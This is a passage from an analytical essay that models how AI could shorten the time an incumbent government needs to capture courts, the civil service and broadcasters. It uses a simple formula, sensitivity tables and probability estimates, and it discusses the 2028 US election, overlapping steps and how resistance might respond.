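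The estimate for the civil service changes most. Without AI, it is four and a half years, made up of 36 months of labour to find loyal replacements and train them, six months of calendar time for notice periods and public consultation, and 12 months of consent for officials who refuse or sue. With AI, the total falls to less than two years, but the government first has to approve the AI. If that took 18 months, as it did when Anthropic sought clearance for top secret work, the total would rise to almost 40 months, longer than the assumed transition.

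A government can already capture a public broadcaster quickly, so AI makes little difference to whether it could do so within three years. But AI could make a captured broadcaster more useful to the government, which would need fewer journalists willing to produce propaganda.

The last column is an extreme case. Forethought argues that loyal AI could replace the officials and soldiers whose obedience a leader now needs. AI could not replace the legislators whose votes change the law. In the civil service example, most of the consent required is obedience, so AI might remove much of the need for it. In the court example, most of the consent required is votes, so the four months would disappear only if the leader ignored parliament.

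A leader who could safely ignore parliament could also ignore legal timetables. A judge's nine-year term, for example, protects the judge only if someone will enforce it. If AI soldiers and officials obeyed only the leader, both C and K could fall to zero, and the four-year capture in the first example would take 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. AI that replaces people who can refuse orders is therefore much more dangerous than AI that only works quickly.

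### Which inputs matter most?

Here is the first example again, with L at two years, C and K at one year each, and a tenfold speed-up. Each row changes only one input.

| Input | Total if the input is halved | Total if the input is doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Labour (L) | 2.1 years | 2.4 years |
| Speed-up (s) | 2.4 years | 2.1 years |
| Calendar (C) | 1.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Consent (K) | 1.7 years | 3.2 years |

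Once AI works ten times faster, an extra year of labour adds only about five weeks to the total time, but an extra year of waiting for a date or a vote still adds a year. The first gains in speed also save the most time. If the work would otherwise take two years, doubling its speed saves a year, while going from ten times to a hundred times the original speed saves about nine weeks.

This makes the result less sensitive to disagreements about how capable AI will become. A twofold speed-up would be enough to finish in three years, but no speed-up would make 18 months possible, because the calendar and consent steps alone take two years. A country that wants more protection would therefore gain more from staggered terms or a supermajority rule than from making the legal work harder, as long as someone enforces those rules.

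### From the start of a decline to a finished capture

A capture that takes 2.2 years can finish within a three-year transition only if it begins in the first 0.8 years. The table combines this limit with the 2.4% annual chance that a decline begins.

| Length of transition | Without AI (4 years to capture) | Tenfold speed-up (2.2 years) | Tenfold speed-up, no consent needed (1.2 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
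| 18 months | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| 3 years | 0% | 1.9% | 4.3% |
| 5 years | 2.4% | 6.6% | 8.8% |

The percentages count every decline that begins as a successful attempt at capture, so in this respect they are too high. They also exclude any increase in attempts caused by AI. If a better chance of success led more incumbents to try, and the annual chance of an attempt doubled, the percentages would roughly double.

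If each of the 74 democracies that were not declining at the end of 2025 has a 1.9% chance of being captured within three years, we should expect one or two completed captures in that time. The 13 that were already declining may matter more, because their governments have already made some progress toward capture. Eight of them appeared on V-Dem's list only in the past two years, so many of their checks on power may still work.

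In the United States, the presidential term is an important limit. If AI that can automate all white-collar work arrived at the end of 2027, less than 13 months of Trump's term would remain, compared with the 16 months for the court and 22 for the civil service in the table above. But Trump's administration has already removed watchdogs and job protections, and a successor from the same party could continue this. If the forecasts are right, the November 2028 election is unusually important, because the winner could govern through most of the transition.

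### Does the past tell us anything about this?

One objection is that no past case resembles a rapid AI transition. Even without AI, the United States would be hard to compare with earlier cases. *Democratic Resilience in the United States* points out that no other country at serious risk of losing its democracy has been nearly as rich as the United States, where income is almost $90,000 per person. In an often-cited study, Adam Przeworski and co-authors found that no democracy had failed in a country richer than Argentina was before its 1976 coup.

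Treisman warns that forecasts like his hold only if past patterns continue, and AI could also change those patterns. In one version of his model, each additional percentage point of economic growth was associated with about an 8% lower risk of democratic breakdown. If that relationship held, an AI boom that raised growth by ten points would cut the risk by more than half. But growth may have protected democracy partly because it came with educated citizens whose work the state needed. If AI produced growth without them, oil might be a better comparison, and oil was associated with a higher risk of breakdown in one of his datasets.

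The objection applies more strongly to the 2.4% rate than to the formula. The rate depends on how leaders and citizens behaved in the past, and AI could change that behaviour. The calendar steps depend mostly on written rules, which an analyst can look up for a particular country. For a court, the analyst could replace the invented 12 months with the dates when its judges' terms end.

### What if the steps overlap?

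Adding L/s, C and K assumes that the three kinds of step happen one after another. In practice, a government can draft laws and recruit officials while it waits for a judge to retire. If all three kinds could happen at the same time, the total would equal the longest of them. In the first example, the total would then be two years instead of four without AI, and one year instead of 2.2 with it.

The true figure is probably somewhere in between, because some steps have to happen in order. For example, a government may need a friendly court before it can safely dismiss protected officials. The sum is therefore closer to an upper limit, unless resistance adds delays.

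An incumbent can also attack several institutions at once. With AI, capturing the court, civil service and broadcaster one after another would take about 41 months. Capturing all three at once would take 22 months, the time needed for the civil service, which is the slowest. Governments have rarely had enough capable and loyal staff to do this, and AI could remove that limit. Simultaneous capture might matter more than the speed of any single capture, because opponents would have to defend every institution at the same time.

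### Would fast capture provoke fast resistance?

People notice sudden changes, and the incumbent then finds it harder to get votes and obedience. In South Korea, for example, resistance ended martial law in six hours. In the formula, this difficulty would increase K. If moving fast raised K from one year to 2.8, the total would be 0.2 + 1 + 2.8 = 4 years, and the incumbent would have gained nothing from AI.

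But capture does not always meet resistance. Bukele faced little when he replaced El Salvador's constitutional judges, because he was popular and had enough votes in the legislature. Resistance has also usually needed time to work. The V-Dem Institute finds that in countries that recovered, the decline stopped on average within four years of its start, or about one electoral cycle. A capture that took 2.2 years could be complete before then.

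Opponents can use AI too, but they face the same kinds of delay. Lawyers could draft a challenge in an afternoon and still wait months for a hearing, and a campaign can't bring forward an election. Suppose opponents need one year of work, one year of waiting for dates and one year to win people over. Without AI, they need three years and the incumbent in the first example needs four, so they stop the capture with a year to spare. If AI makes both sides' work ten times faster, the opponents need 2.1 years and the incumbent 2.2, so they stop it with only about five weeks to spare. If only the incumbent has AI, the capture is complete more than nine months before the opponents can stop it.
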